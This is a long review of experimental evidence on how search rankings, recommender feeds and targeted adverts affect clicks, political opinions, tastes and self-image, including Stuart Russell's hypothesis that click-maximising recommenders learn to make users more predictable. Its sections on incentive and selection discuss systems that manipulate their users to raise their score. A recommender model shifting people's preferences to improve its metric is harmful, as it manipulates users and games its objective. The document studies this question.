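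Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, or 44% fewer clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half its clicks. Google's performative power over clicks on the first result was therefore at least 0.27 for these participants.

Adverts and boxes added to the effect. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks in second place on a page with adverts and boxes than in first place on a page without them. These searches were only 3.2% of the total, so this figure is less certain than the others.

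The experiment also separated the effect of position from the quality of the ranking. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so any of these orders would have looked right judging by click logs alone. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than its usual second or third result did there. Google's order therefore partly reflected what people wanted, but it also influenced what they chose.

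The experimenters recruited people they knew or contacted directly, so the participants may not be typical. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places.

A more important limit is that the experiment measured only immediate clicks. The extension chose a new arrangement for each search, and the analysis assumed that a swap didn't affect the participant's later searches. That assumption is reasonable for a small swap that nobody notices, but it excludes the lasting changes in users that matter most for a news feed. To detect those, an experimenter would have to keep each person on the same arrangement for weeks, as Google did with its adverts.

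### What researchers can get from platforms

Outside researchers have lost some of their access to social media data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter (now X) ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer a recommender that doesn't use personal profiles (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These duties apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026.

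Access to platform data has been slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Article 40(12) of the Act covers public data, and Article 40(4) covers data that only the platform holds. As of mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4). Applicants must work at academic institutions, study a systemic risk and apply separately for each platform. Most applications go to the Irish regulator because most large platforms are established in Ireland.

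Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. These would be more useful than a much larger set of ordinary logs, because random assignment separates the system's effect from self-selection and from changes in users that would have happened anyway.

The recommender without profiles could provide a partial substitute. A researcher could recruit volunteers and choose at random who switches to it. Without random assignment, the comparison would mix the effect of profiling with other differences between the groups, since people who choose this recommender probably differ from those who don't. The experiment would measure the effect of personalisation, but not of the feed as a whole.

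### From influence to incentive and selection

Experiments like these can establish influence. To show incentive, an outsider also needs the firm's score, and to show selection, they need a record of how the firm trained its system or chose between versions.

Suppose a regulator obtains the results of an A/B test at the news site. Both versions started with equal numbers of partisans and moderates. Version A kept all its readers and predicted 77% of their choices correctly. Version B lost half its moderates and predicted 80% correctly, with 90% accuracy on partisans and 60% on the remaining moderates. Because the site assigned readers at random, the departures are good evidence that Version B drove moderates away.

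To check for an incentive, the regulator can recalculate B's accuracy as if moderates still made up half the audience. If the moderates who left were as hard to predict as those who stayed, B's accuracy would be 75%, so the departures added 5 points. B's accuracy is 3 points higher than A's with the departures counted, but 2 points lower without them. If the site's records show that it launched B because of its higher accuracy, then the points gained by driving moderates away decided the choice, which would be evidence of selection.

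The same recalculation wouldn't work if B had narrowed its readers' interests instead of driving some away, because the changed readers would still be in the sample. The regulator would need the site to try B on new readers B hadn't yet influenced and see how much of B's advantage remained. If the behaviour arose while a single version was training, there would be no competing versions to compare, and the regulator would need a retraining test like the one Kenton and colleagues propose. That test requires the firm's code, its training data and a realistic model of its users, none of which an outside experiment on clicks can supply.

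## Do recommender systems change what people do and want?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that recommender systems already steer their users. He thought a system that maximises clicks would do better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks became more predictable, than by showing them what they already like to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system would learn to push its users towards the extremes, and Russell counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

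The hypothesis combines four claims that need separate evidence:

- Feeds change what people do.
- Feeds change what people want or believe, and the change lasts.
- The change makes people more predictable.
- Training favoured the system's behaviour because predictable users raise its score.

Researchers have run large experiments on behaviour and political opinions but have studied predictability much less. The companies keep most of the evidence about training private.

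### More clicks or more predictable users?

A system that maximises clicks doesn't always gain from predictable users. Suppose a reader of the news site clicks on 40% of sport stories and 40% of politics stories, and the site can choose which kind to show. The table gives three ways the reader might change. The last column is the average squared error of a model that knows the reader's true click rates, tested on an equal mix of both kinds of story.

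| Reader | Sport | Politics | Highest click rate the site can get | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Swaps sport for politics | 10% | 70% | 70% | 0.15 |
| Loses interest in both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Becomes keener on both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Russell's argument fits a reader who switches from sport to politics and becomes both easier to predict and more likely to click. But a reader who loses interest in everything is perfectly predictable and worthless to the site, while one who becomes keener on everything clicks more and is slightly harder to predict. Evidence that a feed raises engagement therefore doesn't show that it makes people more predictable.

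Even where a recommender system could score higher by changing its users, training may not produce this behavior, because the gain could be small and slow compared with the gain from finding posts that people already like.

### What people click, watch and follow

Counting clicks on recommendations exaggerates how much behaviour the recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) cites click-based estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30% of a site's activity. It gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway.

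Experiments that change the recommendations avoid this problem. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. Some participants always got two videos from each side of the debate, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

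The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Neither result requires a change in taste, because the slanted lists contained more videos of one kind, and people choosing from them at random would have shifted by about 12 points.

Slanted recommendations did not reliably keep people watching longer, either. In one study, they increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video. In another, they reduced it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video. Both effects were large relative to the average session of 23 minutes.

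*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what people watched on YouTube with what they would have watched if they had let the recommender choose. The study used the viewing histories of 125 people, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations.

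On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person watched. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewing history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing partisan viewers towards more extreme videos than they would have chosen themselves. They don't show where those viewers' tastes came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between person and bot to the person's own preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped to form those preferences. Bots have no tastes, so their behaviour can't show whether recommendations change tastes. YouTube also changed its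 algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, so a study from 2023 can't test the system that early critics described.

Other audits of YouTube disagree with each other. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble (recommendations that mostly match a user's earlier choices), especially for right-leaning users. Another, covering 800 political channels, found that the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones.

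Changes in behaviour can outlast the recommendations that prompted them. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks using either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Because of these new follows, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed, so turning the algorithm off would not have undone its effect.

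### Experiments on political opinions

Most research on whether feeds change minds concerns affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of posts from sources with the user's political leaning from 53.7% to 36.2%. A companion experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues summarise, replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People then used the platforms less, but the experimenters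 detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

Later experiments selected posts by tone instead of source, and used browser extensions to do so without the platforms' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to score political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down some users' feeds, and added such posts to other users' feeds.

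*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

The effects below are given in degrees, points on a 0-to-1 scale, or standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

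| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 people, 3 months | About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | None detected on eight measures; results rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, 7 weeks | X's algorithm switched on or off | On: views on policy and news 0.12 s.d. more conservative. Off: no significant effect. Polarisation did not change significantly in either case |
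| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, 7 days | Hostile posts demoted or added | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party when demoted, 2.5 degrees colder when added |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, up to 6 months | Five new rankings | Polarisation 0.027 s.d. lower; gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | Mostly none; two groups moved by 0.03 and 0.05 points |

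The effects are small, but affective polarisation in the United States also rises slowly. Stray and colleagues put the long-run increase at about 0.6 degrees a year, so their new rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of it.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. The average effect that Stray and colleagues detected is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so Nyhan and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size on Facebook in 2020.

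The experiments also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups, though only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was about politics. Piccardi and colleagues chose people who saw plenty of politics on X, and removed about 91% of the hostile posts from the feeds they filtered. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this difference helps explain why the results differ, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warned against assuming that the effect would be the same size in less political feeds or outside the most heated phase of an election.

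Seeing more opposing views doesn't reliably reduce polarisation. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes an experiment by Bail and colleagues in which a month of seeing opposing views made Republicans substantially more conservative, with no significant change among Democrats. In another experiment, seeing opposing views reduced hostility. The simulated recommender that polarised its users before serving them partisan stories relied on users moving away from views they disliked. Controlled experiments have found little evidence that people do this, so the simulation's central assumption may not hold for most users.

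It is also unclear how long these changes last. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings towards the other party only one day after their experiment ended. Participants had reported less anger and sadness while reading the cleaner feed, but by the final survey that difference was no longer significant. Stray and colleagues surveyed people while the new rankings were still running, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts after the old ranking returns. They think six months was long enough for people to finish adjusting, which would mean the effect persists for as long as the new ranking does.

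### What a null result can miss

Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted less than half an hour, which seems too short for a test of radicalisation, but they point out that much shorter exposures often change opinions. They reviewed ten years of experiments in one leading journal and found that people typically saw the persuasive material for 101 seconds. Their own surveys could also detect small changes, because in some conditions moderates who began with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one. The study is strong evidence against the claim that a few slanted recommendations will radicalise an ordinary viewer, but it is weak evidence about years of use or about a small group of unusually susceptible people. Liu and colleagues add that they recruited close to as many participants as they could for such long sessions, so a much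 smaller effect may be impossible to detect in this way.

An experiment can also find no effect because the feed has already changed its users. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants were using X's algorithm. Switching it off didn't change their opinions, but switching it on for the others made their views on policy and current events more conservative. If the algorithm works partly by leading people to follow new accounts, those accounts will still be in the feed after someone turns the algorithm off. The Meta experiment with chronological feeds would then have found no effect even if the algorithm had once changed its users.

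This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from people who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics and found the same pattern, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. They also gave each person one feed for the whole experiment, so they couldn't directly test whether the change persists when the same person's algorithm is switched on and then off again.

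Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues report that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. But they also lost everything else on Facebook, so the result doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

An experiment that compares groups of users can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. Suppose an algorithm rewards angry posts, and journalists and politicians respond by writing angrier ones. People in the comparison group, who have a chronological feed, will read those posts too. Both groups may become more hostile by the same amount, and the experiment would then find no difference between them.

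*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a whole online debate. In the model, a chronological feed consistently reduces the segregation between camps, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant change in individuals' polarisation. Stray and colleagues likewise expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who post for a living would adapt to them.

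Effects on a whole population can also be smaller than those on individuals. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research showing that closing Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere.

These gaps are not evidence that feeds radicalise people. The null results make it unlikely that feeds like these were quickly changing most users' politics. Proponents of Russell's hypothesis now have to argue for effects that are slow, small, or shared by everyone on a platform.

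### Opinions are not the same as tastes

Russell's hypothesis is about changes in what users want. The large experiments mostly measured opinions of parties and policies. Someone can grow more hostile to a party without wanting to read more about politics, and a recommender gains clicks only from what people want to read.

Nyhan and colleagues' data come somewhat closer to measuring tastes. When posts from like-minded sources became rarer, people engaged with fewer of them in total but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. Their appetite for such posts had apparently not faded after weeks of seeing fewer. But demotion may have filtered out the duller posts, which would raise the rate of engagement even if nobody's appetite had changed.

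Google's experiments on adverts detected a lasting change in people's willingness to click. This may be a change in belief rather than taste, because people who have seen good adverts learn that clicking is worthwhile.

Laboratory experiments show that a recommender can influence how much people say they like something. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed participants manipulated ratings, presented as a recommender's predictions for them, and then asked for their own ratings. People who saw a higher prediction gave a higher rating, even when they had just watched the television programme they were rating. The effect grew steadily with the size of the manipulation and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

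Franklin (2022) describes a related experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly changed the answers that participants had given about their views. Many participants then altered their views to match the false record. Both experiments show that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, but neither shows that a recommender can give someone a taste that lasts for months.

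When ratings shift toward the displayed predictions, a recommender also looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system displays a prediction of four and the viewer gives it three and a half. The recorded error is half a star, although the prediction was a full star too high. If the company trains its next model on that rating, the new model will learn a taste that the old model partly created.

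Even when people's tastes don't change, their feeds can also fill up with material they say they don't want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten posts in each user's engagement-based feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of the posts in random order.

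The posts that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 s.d.) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 s.d.). Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's posts slightly more than the others overall (0.06 s.d.), but wanted its political posts less (0.18 s.d.). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The simplest explanation is that the system adapted to how people react rather than to what they would choose on reflection. An angry feed is therefore weak evidence that its readers have come to want angry posts.

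Ranking posts by what people say they want may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. But hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

### Has anyone measured predictability?

None of these experiments tested whether a feed makes its users easier to predict. Those who argue that it does generally base their case on how recommenders work. Franklin, for example, argues that showing users a narrow selection of content makes them more predictable, often without anyone intending it, and that this benefits the system's owners.

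Most research on predictability doesn't ask whether recommender systems change what people do and want. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) reports that very little work has studied the predictability of recommender systems. It cites an analysis of electronic payments which found that people's visits to shops were less predictable in the short run and more predictable in the long run. That long-run regularity may come from ordinary habits, such as buying groceries on the way home, and doesn't depend on a recommender.

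*Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems using Structural Complexity Metrics* (Abeliuk and Campos, 2024) proposes a measure of how predictable a dataset is. The method is to slightly alter the record of which users chose which items and check how well its main patterns survive. Stable patterns indicate simple data that an algorithm can predict easily. On real datasets, the measure correlates with how well leading algorithms perform.

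Applying this measure to a platform's logs from before and after an algorithm change would not settle Russell's claim, because the logs reflect both what people wanted and what the platform showed them.

A direct test would need to give everyone the same choices at the end. Researchers could randomly assign people to different feeds for several months, then show them all the same randomly selected posts for a few days. They would fit a model for each group on half of the responses and test it on the other half. If people from the algorithmic feed were easier to predict, the feed would have made them more predictable. The X experiment randomly assigned people to feeds, but its final survey measured attitudes instead of responses to a common set of posts. The test could also reveal a change that Russell's argument doesn't cover, such as people becoming harder to predict because a feed widened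 their interests.

### From changed opinions to steering

Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. showed that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. But researchers designed those rankings, so the results don't show that a platform's own algorithm uses this influence to gain clicks.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the real algorithm behind X's feed. Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and changed people's opinions, but the change in opinions may not have contributed to the rise in engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one, so people may have used X more because the posts were more popular. The change in opinions could then be a side effect of the algorithm favouring conservative posts. Showing that the algorithm had an incentive to change opinions would require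 evidence that people clicked more because their opinions had changed.

If polarised users were more valuable to platforms, a less polarising feed might reduce the time people spend there. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings cut daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by about 19 seconds on X. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 paper found no significant effect on engagement, and hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts. The later published version apparently found that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. These mixed results mainly concern how people respond to different posts, and give little information about whether a changed user is worth more to a platform than an unchanged one.

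The result for X gives sceptics an argument. If outside researchers could increase the time people spent on X by reordering and adding posts, X's own system had missed some of the gains available from matching posts to people's existing tastes. It seems less likely, then, that the system had learned to gain from changing those tastes over months, where the reward is slower and harder to detect. The argument is only suggestive, because the experiment was limited to desktop use and X may optimise for something other than time.

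A change in users' tastes would not show selection either, because the change can be a side effect, as it is for the algorithms in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*.

All of these experiments ended by early 2025, and the systems they studied have since changed. AI agents now test versions of YouTube's recommender and select for longer-term results, so slow changes in users are more likely to affect which version is chosen. The earlier experiments can't show how often this happens.

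## Do recommender systems change how people see themselves?

The large experiments on feeds mostly measured what people thought of parties and policies. A recommender could also change what people think of themselves, such as how attractive, outdoorsy or confident they believe they are. People may read a recommendation as a statement about who they are, which requires them to believe that the system chose the item for them personally. The feed may also change whom they compare themselves with, which can happen even if they don't know that a system is involved.

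### Advertisements as labels

Labelling people can change their behaviour. In a classic experiment, calling people charitable after they had donated made them more likely to donate again. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, tested whether an advert can have a similar effect without describing the reader. Someone who sees an advert for hiking boots and knows it was based on their browsing history may conclude that the advertiser considers them outdoorsy. Summers and colleagues call this an implied social label.

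In one experiment, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The experimenters told some students that the advert was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say that the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

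The effect extended beyond the advertised product. *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, an article in The Conversation by the same researchers, describes an experiment with an advert for an environmental product. People who thought they were shown the advert because of their browsing saw themselves as "greener" and were more interested in donating to an environmental charity. Making the product more attractive would not by itself explain the interest in donating.

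A label may only need to be plausible to work. Summers and colleagues conclude that it must be accurate, because adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. But the explanation given for the restaurant advert was false, since every student saw the same advert.

A later experiment supports this reading. French (2018), in *Algorithmic mirrors*, gave 117 women a career recommendation that supposedly came from their Facebook activity. Each woman was randomly assigned either a stereotypically feminine career, such as nurse or librarian, or a stereotypically masculine one, such as lawyer or chief executive. Women who received a feminine career rated themselves lower on masculinity, leadership ability and self-confidence than women who received a masculine one. The recommendations affected how the women described themselves even though they contained no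 information about the women. The comparison doesn't show whether the feminine careers lowered the ratings or the masculine careers raised them.

Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, tested unflattering adverts, such as those for weight-loss products, on 120 people and found some evidence that these adverts can temporarily worsen people's view of themselves. The data did not support Petro's hypothesis that this happens because personalised adverts make people feel observed. With five groups of about 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

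These experiments give reasonable evidence that people adjust their self-descriptions to fit what they think a system has inferred about them, at least for a short time. They varied what people believed about a system, not the system itself. The restaurant experiment also suggests that advertisers have an incentive to encourage this effect, because students who accepted the label were more willing to buy. There is little sign that ad targeting has been selected for the effect, since advertisers had been reluctant to publicise their targeting because of privacy concerns, and few people recognised the small blue icon that marks a targeted advert.

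### Seeing oneself in a feed

Unlike most advertisers, TikTok tells every user that what they see was chosen for them, by calling its main feed "For You". For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in California about the feed. Most believed that the algorithm had worked out who they were from what they watched. They liked feeds that reflected many of their interests and disliked ones that were out of date. One student was tired of Instagram showing her Disney posts long after she had lost interest. Lee and colleagues compare the feed to a crystal because users see many changing facets of themselves in it, and recognise parts of themselves in the strangers it shows them.

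Some students tried to correct their feeds by marking videos as "not interested", and one liked more posts by Black creators because her feed had shown her mostly white ones. A few were uncomfortable because the feed had picked up interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods. A change in someone's clicks may therefore reflect an attempt to make the feed match their self-image, rather than an effect of the feed on that self-image.

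Younger users describe similar experiences. In interviews reported in The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds*, people aged 13 to 17 tended to treat their feeds as a reliable mirror. Some users say they learned something new about themselves from their feeds. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* examines accounts by people who say TikTok revealed their sexuality to them, and Real Life's *Mirror of your mind* describes users wondering why the app seems to treat them as having ADHD or a drinking problem.

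Interviews like these can show how people interpret a feed, and they confirm that many people read recommendations as statements about themselves. They can't show that the feed changed anyone, because they include no earlier measurement or comparison group. A student who says TikTok knows her well may have an accurate feed, or her view of herself may have shifted to match it.

Feeling that a profile is accurate is also weak evidence that it is. Petro describes a study by Hautea and colleagues in which people saw the interests Google or Facebook had assigned them. They often assumed a surprising interest must reflect something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it. Eslami and colleagues similarly found that many people looked for reasons to justify a system's mistakes. The fact that labels have to seem accurate is therefore less reassuring, since people can convince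 themselves that an inaccurate label is right.

### Comparison with other people

A feed can also affect self-image by changing which people a user sees. Much of the concern is about body image on Instagram and TikTok, where users may compare themselves with a stream of unusually thin or fit people.

Experiments confirm that such images can have an immediate effect. In a study presented at an eating disorders conference, Caruana, Wertheim and colleagues (2019) showed 144 women either objectified, Instagram-style images of women or images unrelated to appearance. Body dissatisfaction rose more among those who saw the objectified images, but the rise was smaller if they had first received a short lesson in social media literacy.

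The effect of a single exposure may not last. In *#Fitmom*, an experiment with women who had recently given birth, those who saw body-focused posts were more dissatisfied with their bodies right afterwards than a comparison group, but the difference was gone a month later. A feed can supply similar posts every day, so this result doesn't show that regular exposure is harmless.

### What happens when people cut down

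Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*, studied longer exposure by asking people to use social media less. The 220 participants were Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media on their phones for at least two hours a day. Half had to limit themselves to an hour a day for three weeks, and everyone sent in daily screenshots of their phone's usage tracker. The limited group cut its average use from 168 minutes a day to 78, while the other group's use rose slightly.

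On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with appearance rose from 2.95 to 3.15 among students who limited their social media use, and from 2.72 to 2.76 in the other group. Satisfaction with weight rose from 3.16 to 3.32 and from 3.01 to 3.02, respectively. This is some of the most direct evidence that social media use affects body image, but the students knew whether they had cut down, and may have answered more positively because they expected to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* raises this concern about reduction experiments in general, and argues that a group told to carry on as usual may not be an adequate control.

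A more recent experiment, *Causal effects of social media use* (2025), asked young adults who used social media heavily to use it less, but detected no significant improvement in their self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional well-being. Self-esteem is broader than satisfaction with one's appearance, so both results could be right.

The largest experiment measured mood instead of self-image. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid about a quarter of each group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week. Because everyone deactivated for at least a week, participants' expectations should have differed less between the groups than in most such experiments.

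People who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 better. On average across both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Reason magazine (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

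For Instagram, the improvement was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the concern about body image, since critics of Instagram worry most about young women. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the effect differed by age and sex fell slightly short of the usual standard for significance. They also found no clear difference in the effect between people who started out in a worse mood and those who started out in a better one, so their results don't support the idea that distressed users are especially vulnerable.

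### How large is the harm?

Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found an average effect on mental health that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two leading critics of social media, replied in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel, that this result came from errors, including wrong effect sizes and sample sizes. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected that Ferguson had not examined whether the length of an intervention mattered. They reanalysed his 27 studies and concluded that cutting down on social media helps.

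In *Governments are pushing teen social media bans*, the researcher Matthew Jané recounts that both Ferguson's analysis and Haidt and Rausch's had problems, and that a corrected version still gave no convincing evidence of an effect. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, Jané adds that Ferguson's critics had divided the studies at an arbitrary cut-off and relied on a database with incorrect effect sizes.

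A newer meta-analysis, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), found that people who cut down had fewer symptoms than comparison groups, by about 0.28 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Results varied a good deal between studies. Longer interventions did not work significantly better than shorter ones, which counts against the idea that Ferguson found nothing because he mixed long experiments with short ones. Giving up social media entirely did not work better than limiting it. One possible reason is that people who give it up also lose information, support and contact with friends, a drawback that *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* emphasises.

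An effect of this size matters more if many people are close to becoming ill. If symptoms follow a bell curve and the worst-affected 10% of people count as depressed, an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations for everyone would reduce that share to about 6%. An improvement of 0.06, the size Allcott and colleagues found for mood after people left Facebook, would reduce it only to 9%. A small average effect can therefore prevent many cases, but how many depends heavily on which estimate is right and on whether everyone benefits equally.

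In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) combine seven kinds of evidence, including experiments, surveys of young people and their parents, companies' internal documents and studies that follow people over time. They conclude that social media has harmed enough adolescents to raise rates of mental illness in many Western countries. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) urge caution about summaries of this literature. They compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that fewer than 1% of the sources overlapped, so reports can disagree simply because they draw on different studies.

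Critics of social media can also argue that experiments on individuals understate the harm. A teenager who leaves Instagram still goes to school with people who use it, and may still judge her appearance by its standards. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues) summarises research which found that many young people would want a significant payment to give up Instagram and TikTok on their own, but would pay to have the platforms removed from their whole community. This suggests that much of the harm comes from other people's use, which an experiment on scattered volunteers can't remove.

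International comparisons make it harder to blame social media for the whole decline in youth well-being. Helliwell and colleagues report that since 2006–2010 young people's well-being has fallen only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although young people elsewhere use social media in similar ways. Among 15-year-old girls in the UK and Ireland, life satisfaction differed four times as much between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school as between light and heavy users of social media. They still consider heavy use an important part of the explanation in some countries. These comparisons are correlational, though, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

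### The ranking, the platform and the other users

People who leave Instagram lose everything else on the platform along with its recommender, so even a large effect of leaving would not show that the recommender was responsible. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps. The result therefore compares Instagram with the apps that replaced it, and people who switched to TikTok may have kept seeing similar bodies.

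Helliwell and colleagues report that in Latin American survey data, people who use platforms built for keeping in touch tend to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tend to be less happy. Algorithmic ranking may contribute to this difference, but the two kinds of platform also differ in what people post and who uses them.

Changing the ranking while people stay on the platform is a better test. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they used TikTok less, enjoyed it less and had more control over their use. Everyone had the personalised feed first, so novelty may have contributed to these differences. The results are evidence that personalisation keeps people watching, but they don't show whether it changes how people see themselves.

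An experiment could separate the two ways of changing self-image by varying both the feed and what people believe about it:

| | Users believe the feed is personal | Users believe everyone gets the same feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Personalised feed** | Labels and changed comparisons | Changed comparisons only |
| **Same feed for everyone** | Labels only | Neither |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of users reading the feed as a label, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the selection. Summers and colleagues' restaurant experiment corresponds to the bottom row. The top right cell would be the hardest to create, because users might notice that a feed presented as common to everyone closely matched their own interests.

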